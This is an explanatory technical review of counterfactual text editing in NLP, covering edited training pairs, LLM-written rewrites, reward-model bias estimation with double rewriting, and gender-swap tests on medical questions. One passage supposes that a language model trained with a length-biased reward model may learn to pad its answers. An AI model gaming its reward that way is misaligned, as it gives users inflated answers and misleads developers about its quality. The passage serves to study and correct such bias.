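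The premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The number of children matches the premise in both versions, so a classifier trained on many such pairs learns to ignore numbers. It may then wrongly accept the hypothesis that three children are eating something.

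Joshi and He show this with a linear model.

1. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Each example has relevant features with average yμᵣ and spurious features with average yμₛ, plus independent noise. In new data, the relevant features keep their relationship with the label, while the spurious ones may lose it.
3. A least-squares classifier trained on unedited data gives weight to both kinds, because both predict the label.
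4. A complete edit shifts the relevant features by −2yμᵣ, to the average of the opposite class, and reverses the label. The spurious features stay the same and now occur equally with both labels, so their weight falls to zero. What remains is the robust classifier, which is the best one that uses only relevant features.
5. An incomplete edit shifts only some of the relevant features, with average yμᵣ₁. The rest now also occur equally with both labels, so the classifier ignores them along with the spurious ones.

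Their Proposition 1 states when incomplete edits are worse than none. It assumes that all the noise variances are 1, that μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, and that the spurious features are pure noise in the test data. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and that of the robust classifier. Let m be the squared length of μᵣ₁, which is the share of the relevant signal that the editors change. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if

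m < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767

The threshold should be 0.5. The proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited relevant features, which exists because both depend on the label. When the correlation is included, the error is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)) after incomplete edits and 1/6 without edits, and the two are equal at m = 0.5. If editors change 60% of the signal (m = 0.6), the errors are 0.125 and 0.167, so the edits help. The main conclusion still holds, because changing too little of the signal is worse than changing nothing.

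The threshold also depends on how the new data differ from the old. If the spurious correlation reverses instead of disappearing, the error without edits rises to 7/18, or about 0.39, and incomplete edits help whenever m is above 1/8. The model therefore shows that incomplete edits can do harm, but it is little help in estimating how often they will.

The harm seems more likely in natural language inference than in film reviews. In inference, one mismatch with the premise is enough to create a contradiction, so an editor can leave everything else matching. But editors of film reviews are told to keep the review coherent, and one who makes a review hostile but leaves "8 stars out of 10" at the end hasn't followed that instruction.

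### Edits that help with one change and hurt with another

Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. They also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 unedited examples for comparison. The table shows accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words ("lexical") | Inserted words ("insert") | Negation |
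|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.16% | 74.94% | 69.25% |
| Replaced words | 79.70% | 68.61% | 66.00% |
| Inserted words | 67.83% | 79.30% | 55.00% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.14% | 76.43% | 66.75% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it on replaced words from 75.16% to 67.83%, as the linear model would suggest. Some of these losses depend on the sample. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with other subsets of the data, the gap on replaced words shrank to about 4 points, and training on replaced words no longer hurt accuracy on insertions.

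The harm also mostly disappeared when edited examples made up only 10% of a training set of 7,000. Including more types of edit while keeping the total number of examples fixed improved accuracy on a different inference data set. The practical advice is therefore to collect varied edits and mix them with plenty of ordinary data.

Editors can also strengthen the associations they are supposed to remove. The quickest way to contradict a premise is often to insert "not", and hypotheses with negation words were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the original. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on test examples where a negation word does not signal a contradiction.

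Joshi and He found a similar change for word overlap. Among hypotheses that take nearly all their words from the premise, the share of entailments was higher in the edited data. They could not show that this harmed the classifier, because it scored below 10% on the relevant test with either kind of training.

### Pairs that only remove swear words

If every pair in a toxicity data set consists of a comment with a swear word and the same comment without it, only the swear words predict the label, and they predict it perfectly. A classifier trained on these pairs learns to equate toxicity with swearing, so it will flag friendly swearing and miss hateful claims made in polite words. ParaDetox workers often could not rewrite such claims.

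The same pairs would do less harm if used for measurement, because running an existing moderation model on both versions still correctly estimates the effect of swearing on its output.

Other flaws matter more for measurement than for training. If editors shorten every film review, comparing an original with its edited version also measures the effect of length. A classifier trained on the pairs won't learn a false link between length and sentiment as long as editors shorten positive and negative reviews equally, because length then doesn't predict the label. In ParaDetox, workers only rewrote toxic text as civil text, so any consistent change in length would predict the label.

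Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers trained on human edits in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. The editors had rewritten sexist posts to be non-sexist, hateful posts to be harmless, and harmless posts to be hateful. With these edits in the training data, BERT missed 33% of sexist posts in a set of posts that mentioned gender, down from 64%, but it wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones, up from 16%. False alarms rose in seven of eight comparisons across two tasks, two test sets and two kinds of classifier.

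Part of this rise may come from the classifiers flagging more posts of every kind, which a website could correct by raising the threshold. But false alarms on HateCheck also depended on the type of edit. They were highest when the edits had changed gender or identity words, and mixing in other kinds of edit reduced them without making the classifier worse overall.

### Edits written by language models

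Early attempts to automate the editing did not work well. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four programs designed to reverse the sentiment of a text. The word-based classifier's accuracy on Amazon reviews was between 62.9% and 74.3% when trained with the programs' edits, compared with 79.3% with human edits and 74.5% with the same amount of original data.

Language models then made machine edits more competitive. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that edits by GPT-3.5 raised the accuracy of small sentiment classifiers by about 11 points when training examples were few. But GPT-3.5's edits lowered the score by 4 points on one data set for a harder task, identifying the relationship between two things named in a sentence.

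*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits for detecting sexism and hate speech. Human edits were the most useful single source, with ChatGPT's a close second. But when the researchers checked 100 of ChatGPT's edits for each task, 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits had not changed the true label. ChatGPT also altered more of the text, an average of 11.6 tokens per sexist post compared with 2.4 for people. For example, it changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the writer had no preference between female and male ones.

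Newer models still make some of these mistakes. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models edit texts in six languages. Some edits merely added "not" or returned the text unchanged. Others changed a classifier's prediction without changing the correct label, which is acceptable in a counterfactual explanation but puts a false label into training data. Adding edits by Gemma3-27B to a topic classifier's training data raised its accuracy by 4 points in English but lowered it by 8 points in Swahili.

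The need for such training has also changed since 2019. RoBERTa, which learned from more text than BERT, scored 70.0% on a new inference data set after training on edited pairs and 73.8% after training on unedited examples. In 2023, Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT often detected sexism better than classifiers trained to do so, though it may have already seen some of the test data. A developer can now ask a general language model to sort film reviews instead of training a classifier. *COFFEQA* (2026) says that using counterfactual data to fine-tune large language models "has received limited attention".

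Training on pairs still seems useful for reward models. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify what makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and write versions of the answer that were better or worse in one of these respects. They acknowledge that these rewrites only approximate true counterfactuals. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn to prefer length.

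The remedy is to pair two answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. Neither answers the question, so the longer one should not score higher. Adding these ties worked better than training on the rewrites alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the full method raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. Some of that gain may come from what Gemini has learned about good answers, but pairs produced by a smaller open model also raised accuracy, from 80.6% to 85.2%.

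## Rewriting twice to cancel unwanted changes in reward model tests

When researchers tell a language model to change one attribute of a text, it usually changes others too, for example by correcting the spelling, tidying the formatting or adjusting the tone. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method for testing reward models with such imperfect rewrites. They accept the unwanted changes and have the language model rewrite each text twice, so that both halves of a pair contain them.

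### Three estimates of one effect

Let R(y) be the score a reward model gives to a response y, and let W be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not. Re(y, 1) is y rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is y rewritten to lack it. Reber and colleagues compare three estimates of how much the attribute raises the score.

- The naive estimate is the average score of the responses with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. It involves no rewriting and suffers from confounding.
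- The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with one rewrite. The difference is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the response has the attribute and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if it does not.
- The double-rewrite estimate, which is RATE, puts a rewrite of the rewrite in place of the original. The difference is R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the response has the attribute and R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

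The average over all responses estimates the average treatment effect. The separate averages over responses with the attribute and responses without it estimate the effects on the treated and the untreated, respectively.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trivial attribute, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to a review and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to change only how it starts.

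| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model strongly penalised opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither rewrite has typos.

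Even a change of meaning can cancel in this way. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make another review start with a vowel. The second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend", so both texts in the pair refer to an ex-girlfriend.

The error from a single rewrite depends on whether the original response has the attribute. If fixing the typos adds 2.0 points, the estimate is 2.0 too low when the original has the attribute and 2.0 too high when it lacks it. If a data set has equal numbers of both kinds of original, and typos are equally common in each, these errors cancel in the average treatment effect without a second rewrite. They do not cancel if typos are more common in one group, or if every original is of the same kind, as in ParaDetox.

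### Why the errors cancel

To show when RATE works, Reber and colleagues divide the attributes of a response into three parts: W is the target, Z is everything the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and ξ is everything it might change by accident, such as typos. They then make two assumptions.

1. The rewriter produces the requested value of W, leaves Z alone and draws a new ξ from a distribution that is the same for both directions of rewriting.
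2. The reward is a sum of two parts, A(W, Z) and B(ξ), so the unwanted changes do not interact with the attribute.

Take a response that has the attribute. The two rewrites then have these rewards:

First rewrite: A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)

Second rewrite: A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)

The second rewrite's reward minus the first's is A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁). Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel on average over many responses, leaving the effect of the attribute. The difference for any single pair can still be wrong, because B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) may not be equal.

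The first assumption requires that the rewriter treat both directions equally and that the second rewrite not continue changes the first one began. Suppose the rewriter fixes the typos in 70% of the texts that have them, whichever way it is rewriting, and that typos lower a text's score by 2.0 points. After one rewrite 30% of these texts still have typos, and after two rewrites 9% do, so the average penalties are 0.60 and 0.18. For responses with the attribute, RATE's estimate is 0.42 too high, while the single-rewrite estimate is 1.40 too low, so RATE reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. This matters little for typos in practice, because GPT-4o corrects them nearly every time. It could matter more for gradual changes, such as prose that becomes more formal with each rewrite.

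If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the attribute's effect on the reward model's score in text that a language model has tidied up, rather than in the original text. Suppose the attribute adds 1.0 to the score of a clean response but only 0.5 to one full of typos. RATE compares two clean rewrites, so it finds an effect of 1.0 even when the original is full of typos and the true effect is 0.5.

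Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, and say their theorem proves only that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in some circumstances. Experiments are needed to test whether such rewrites do so in practice.

### Tests with known answers

In the first test, Reber and colleagues added typos to a growing share of the words in film reviews, but only in those that started with a vowel. Typos lower the reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it, so the true effect of an opening vowel is about zero. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

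The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length. That effect should also be about zero, since a long review is not more positive than a short one that expresses the same opinion. The sample had 9,374 reviews (the published counts, which leave out overlong texts, add up to about 9,148). Reber and colleagues varied how closely length was tied to sentiment. At one extreme, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. At the other, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

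The naive estimate changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's did not drift. The second rewrite therefore helped much less here than in the typo test, probably because the text had no added errors for the rewriter to fix.

A third test used 5,148 responses to measure how helpfulness affects a reward model's scores as the helpful responses became increasingly complex. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should not depend on the mix of responses, and RATE's estimate was again the most stable. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with RATE costs only about $60.

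The vowel test is the most convincing of the three because the answer is known and the distortion is large. But it is an easy case for RATE, because avoiding an opening vowel should affect the rest of the text in much the same way as adding one, so the first assumption almost certainly holds. With attributes such as sentiment, the direction of the rewrite may matter more.

Some of the sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish show this. One original, labelled "negative", calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's positive version calls it wonderful, and the version rewritten back to negative calls it disappointing. Their rewards are 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051 respectively, so one rewrite gives an effect of 0.002 and two give 0.052. The double rewrite has created a much stronger contrast than the original text contained. Reber and colleagues recognise the problem and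 attribute it to texts without clear sentiment.

### Do reward models favour long answers?

Many researchers have reported that reward models give higher scores to longer answers. A language model trained with such a reward model may learn to pad its answers. But longer answers may also be better in other ways, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't establish a bias toward length.

Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on several leading reward models. The effects were much smaller when estimated with RATE than with the naive method, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The developers of one model had tried to remove the length bias of an earlier one. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model might penalise complexity instead.

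The paper's appendix gives rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a Reddit question-and-answer dataset. The average effect of a longer answer is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. One short original, about the history of shooting games, has no capital letters. Its longer version scores 0.038 higher than the original but only 0.007 higher than the version GPT-4o produced by shortening the longer one. Most of the gain seems to have come from the tidier writing. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how a second rewrite can remove most of an apparent bias.

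Length is a difficult attribute for this method, however, because making a text longer also adds content. GPT-4o may add useful details or empty repetition, and it mostly removes these additions when it shortens the text again. The additions depend on the direction of rewriting, so they do not cancel, and RATE's estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of whatever GPT-4o tends to add.

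*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting and still found a preference for length. It tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges, with 100 questions for each attribute. The models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. The average effect on scores could still be small, because a model that always scored the longer answer slightly higher would choose it every time. The paper's example of verbosity also changes more than length. The short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress, while the long one adds jogging, a daily duration, cortisol levels and a lot of jargon.

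Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to choose between the versions. A causal method can show that formatting affects the reward, but to decide whether that effect is a fault, we have to compare it with what people want. The reward models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked them too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of these cases. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, they differed more than half the time.

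Newer reward models may have the opposite bias, against verbose answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. Each correct answer had a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a verbose one, averaging 477. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in either version. An older model chose it more often when it was verbose, but several of the newest models chose it less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity.

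Their test avoids some of the difficulty with rewriting because a language model wrote both the concise and the verbose answers, so the verbose ones are not tidied copies of careless human writing. It also keeps correctness fixed, which is easier to check in mathematics than in most subjects.

### Why toxicity may not cancel

Reber and colleagues report no test on toxicity, so this argument is an inference from their assumptions. The first assumption seems likely to fail because some language models often refuse to write toxic paraphrases, as Wang and colleagues found, but readily write polite ones.

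The unwanted changes also differ between removing toxicity and adding it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite hate speech in civil language. The rewrites used fewer distinct words and more standard spelling, and were about 4% longer on average. Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification can also weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. Pletenev and colleagues counted 390 different insults in human-written toxic sentences, but only 293 to 367 when language models made toxic versions of the civil sentences from the same data.

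An example with invented numbers shows how the error can remain. Suppose a plain, civil response scores 2.0. Full-strength insults lower the score by 1.0, typos lower it by 0.4, and an apology raises it by 0.3. The rewriter always fixes typos, but it adds an apology only when it makes a text civil. When it makes a text toxic, it may soften the insults to 40% of their original strength.

| Version | Insults | Typos | Apology | Reward |
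|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic original | Full strength | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Civil rewrite | None | No | Yes | 2.3 |
| Toxic again, insults restored | Full strength | No | No | 1.0 |
| Toxic again, insults softened | 40% strength | No | No | 1.6 |

The true effect of toxicity is −1.0. A single rewrite gives an estimate of 0.6 − 2.3 = −1.7. A double rewrite with full-strength insults gives 1.0 − 2.3 = −1.3, which removes the error from typos but keeps the one from the apology. If the rewriter softens the insults, the double rewrite gives 1.6 − 2.3 = −0.7, which understates the reward model's penalty for toxicity.

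Starting from civil responses does not help. The rewriter first makes the response toxic, for a score of 1.6, and then makes it civil again and adds an apology, for a score of 2.3, so the difference is still −0.7. Errors from fixing typos have opposite signs for the two kinds of original and can balance out, but errors that depend on the direction of rewriting have the same sign for both. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove these errors.

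The stability test that Reber and colleagues used for helpfulness would also miss these errors. Changing how often typos occur in the toxic originals would leave the estimate at −0.7, because the rewriter removes every typo. A stable estimate is good evidence against errors inherited from the data, but not against errors that the rewriter adds every time it rewrites in a given direction.

Refusals cause a further problem. Keeping them means comparing a civil response with "I can't help with that," and discarding them removes pairs selectively, as in ParaTox.

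Researchers can avoid some of this by asking for neutral wording instead of polite wording and having human raters check that the insults in the final version are as severe as those in the original. They could also rewrite neutral text in both directions and count how often apologies, hedges and other likely additions appear.

Another option is to edit the text with fixed rules instead of rewriting it freely. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, shortens redundant text or standardises headings and lists, then discards any version that shares too few words with the original. In some subjects it also discards versions with changed numbers. Fixed rules work for formatting, but no simple rule makes a civil complaint convincingly rude.

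Perfect rewrites may not be necessary. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that judge answers, treats the difference between a judge's scores for two versions as the sum of the effects of the intended change, accidental changes to answer quality, other unwanted changes and noise. Its analysis requires only that the errors be small compared with the effect of the intended change. In the example above, the apology changes the score by 0.3 and the insults change it by 1.0. An error of that size would be acceptable for finding out whether the reward model penalises toxicity at all, but not for estimating by how much.

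### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect of an attribute without rewriting any text. They use texts that people have already written, along with an outcome such as readers' ratings, and adjust statistically so that the rest of the language has the same distribution with and without the attribute.

One part of the adjustment gives more weight to unusual texts. Each comment receives a weight of 1 divided by the share of comments on its topic that have the same toxicity label. In the earlier example, a moderation model adds 0.5 to the score of political comments and 0.1 to the score of toxic ones. If half of all comments are toxic, including 80% of political comments and 20% of the others, a toxic political comment counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and a non-toxic political comment counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times.

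With these weights, political comments make up half of each group. The toxic comments average 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 and the non-toxic ones 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The difference is 0.1, which is the correct answer. The raw gap was 0.4.

The other part is a model g that predicts the outcome Y from the attribute and a numerical summary C of the remaining language. Lin and colleagues combine the two:

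Effect = average of [g(1, C) − g(0, C)] + average of [γ × (Y − g)]

Here γ is the weight, with a minus sign for texts that lack the attribute. The first average is the effect the model predicts, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on real texts. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

Both parts depend on C, which might leave out something important, such as sarcasm, and so cause omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues limit the size of this bias with two measures.

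- Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error of the predictions. A low value means that the summary contains most of what affects the outcome.
- Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight. A low value means that texts with similar summaries include some with the attribute and some without.

The bias is at most σ × ν × C_Y × C_D. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted language could improve the predictions and the weights. The robustness value is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. The true effect could be zero only if C_Y × C_D were at least that large.

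In the example, ν² is 1 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 6.25, so ν is 2.5. If σ is 0.2, the robustness value is 0.1 / (0.2 × 2.5) = 0.2. A richer summary might halve σ to 0.1 but predict toxicity so well that 99% of the comments with one kind of summary are toxic, compared with 1% of those with the other kind. Then ν rises to about 10 and the robustness value falls to 0.1, so the estimate of the effect is less trustworthy even though the richer summary predicts the outcome better.

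Lin and colleagues first tested the method on Amazon reviews, with an artificial outcome that depended on ten categories of words. As they added more categories to the summary, the estimates approached the true effects, and the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss of overlap.

A test on real outcomes was less conclusive. The test used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the results against a clinical trial. Most ways of summarising the posts gave an effect in the right direction, and one came very close to the trial's figure. But the confidence intervals were all wide enough to include both the true effect and zero.

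For testing a reward model, double rewriting will usually be more practical than statistical adjustment, because the model can score any number of new texts and the two versions automatically share a topic. Statistical adjustment is more useful when the outcome is how people reacted to texts in the past, because nobody can ask those readers how they would have reacted to a rewrite. It also avoids the refusals and softened insults that a rewriting model can produce. But if nearly all the comments with a particular style or subject are toxic, there are few civil ones to compare them with, and weighting can't correct for this.

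### Training a reward model on imperfect pairs

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), a method by Srivastava and colleagues, tries to remove unwanted effects, which measurement alone does not do. It trains reward models on rewritten answers and on pairs of answers labeled as ties when placed under unrelated questions.

The training penalty for a tie is −½[log s(d) + log s(−d)], where d is the difference between the two rewards and s is a function that turns a difference into a probability. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Srivastava and colleagues do not have to list the unwanted attributes in advance, which is an advantage over methods that correct for specific attributes, such as length or formatting.

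They also remove generated pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly and with confidence, so that training concentrates on harder ones. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Google's Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| Type of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
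| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six combinations of base model and training format that Srivastava and colleagues tried. Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations and on difficult chat in three.

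A more relevant test for unwanted attributes is reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of the questions and answers without changing their meaning. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, though it had not been trained on them. In a test with more answers to choose from, Srivastava and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 32. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and the rest were ties.

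These results are good evidence that approximate counterfactuals can make a reward model more reliable, but they do not show how much length or formatting still affects its scores. Crome's mathematical analysis does not show this either, because it assumes that improving an answer leaves the unwanted attributes unchanged. A reward model could also fit both kinds of training pair by rewarding length only in answers that are relevant to the question. Training on ties under unrelated questions would not discourage this, since neither answer is relevant there. Using RATE to measure how length affects a reward model's scores for relevant answers, before and after Crome training, would help show whether this happens.

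## Gender swaps compared with ordinary paraphrases in medical questions

A language model sometimes changes its answer to a medical question when researchers change the patient's gender, but it may also do so when they reword the question and leave the gender alone. Yang and colleagues compared the two effects on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender and on 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence.

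The model changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap, but the paraphrases suggest that it would have changed most of those answers after almost any edit. A study that included only the gender swap might have reported the 14.9% as evidence of gender bias.

The paper's abstract gives only these two figures and omits the results for a second model, with 70 billion parameters. That model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model therefore changed fewer answers overall, but there is stronger evidence that it reacts to gender in particular.

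### One gender, many wordings

Yang and colleagues say the problem arises because a text can express the same attribute in many ways. A patient record can indicate that someone is a woman through "female", "she", "wife" or a first name. Any edit that changes the gender must also change some of these words, which may affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to gender.

Epidemiologists know this problem as multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery that any of several surgeons might perform. Let Y(a, k) be a patient's outcome under treatment a when the patient receives version k of it. The usual methods assume that the version makes no difference:

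Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for any two versions k and k′

This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. If it fails, "the effect of surgery" has no single value until we specify who operates. An average over surgeons can still be useful, for example to a patient who cannot choose one, but it depends on how often each surgeon operates.

The average effect of gender in text depends on how the records state it. Suppose that some of a hospital's records give the gender only as "F" or "M" in the first line, and the rest give it through pronouns. Changing "F" to "M" raises the probability of a referral by 0.02, and changing every pronoun raises it by 0.06. The average effect is 0.04 if half of the records use each style, but 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.028 if 80% give the gender only in the first line.

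In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl rejects the argument that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because diet and exercise reduce it with different consequences. In his framework, the effect of obesity refers to an imaginary intervention that changes only obesity. Similarly, we talk about how tire pressure affects the ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes a related debate about whether consistency, the principle that ties hypothetical outcomes to observed ones, is an assumption or a theorem.

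Pearl's argument is harder to apply to a prompt. Organs respond to the amount of fat in the body, whatever put it there, but a language model receives only words. The patient's gender can affect the model only through those words, or perhaps through an internal representation that the model computes from them. The disagreement may not matter much in practice here, because Pearl agrees that real interventions have side effects. On either view, a researcher who edits a prompt needs some way to estimate those side effects.

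Varying the wording of a gender swap can show whether its effect depends on the particular words changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency department triage, changes the gender words and the first name together. It also tests changing only the gender words, which produces records such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". As a control, it replaces the name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha", which changes the wording but not the demographics.

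Kohankhaki et al. (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, note that people write "Black president" but usually just "president" for a white one. Changing "Black president" to "White president" in a test sentence therefore changes how natural the sentence sounds as well as the race, and they suspect that such asymmetries create some of the apparent bias in template tests.

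### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues use ordinary paraphrases to estimate how much a model reacts to rewording in general. Their test has four steps.

1. Make the targeted edit, such as a gender swap, and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original so that about the same share of tokens changes. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it fails, keep the closest attempt that changes fewer tokens than the target.
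3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase, and measure how far each of the last two moves the output.
4. Test whether the targeted edit moves the output more than the paraphrase does.

One patient in the data, described as "28F", writes that sneezing sometimes causes a "somewhat intense ache" in the arms. Swapping the gender changes one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

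Matching the size of the edit matters because bigger paraphrases change more answers. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could look after themselves at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they should see a doctor. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless, and comparing a complete rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would exaggerate the rewrite's effect.

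### Shifts that do not change the answer

The percentages so far are flip rates, meaning the share of cases in which the model's answer changes between the original text and the edited one. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it misses any shift in probability that leaves the answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still answers "yes", so this doesn't count as a flip.

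Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let P be the model's distribution over the answers for the original, Q the distribution for the edited version, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. In the example, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10).

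First sum: 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.10) = 0.024

Second sum: 0.85 × log₂(0.85 / 0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.018

The JSD is the average of the two sums, 0.021. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the answer but has a JSD of only 0.007. A change of ten percentage points gives a larger JSD near the ends of the scale, where the model was more certain.

On the medical exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average JSD was 0.101 for the gender swap and 0.096 for the paraphrase, and the difference was again not significant. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD detected moderate effects far more reliably than the flip rate did.

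### MedPerturb with a baseline

The main re-analysis concerns *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Gourabathina and colleagues took 100 patient cases and had a language model edit each in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and making the language more colourful with words such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and a group of medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the human readers.

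The reported gap is based on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original question predicts the answer to the edited version. It is a poor measure of stability when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says "yes" in 98 of 100 cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A reader who says "yes" half the time and changes one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, has 0.53 bits, so the reader looks more stable. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended extra resources, so part of the gap may come from their lopsided answers.

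Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models and added matched paraphrases. For each edit, the table shows the number of answers it changed per 100, minus the number its paraphrase changed. A negative number means the paraphrase changed more answers.

| Edit | 8B: home | 8B: visit | 8B: resource | 70B: home | 70B: visit | 70B: resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
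| Gender removed | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Uncertain | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Colourful | +17 | +6 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Five measures for each of these 24 combinations made 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. If no edit had any effect beyond that of its paraphrase, chance would produce about one significant result in every two such sets of tests.

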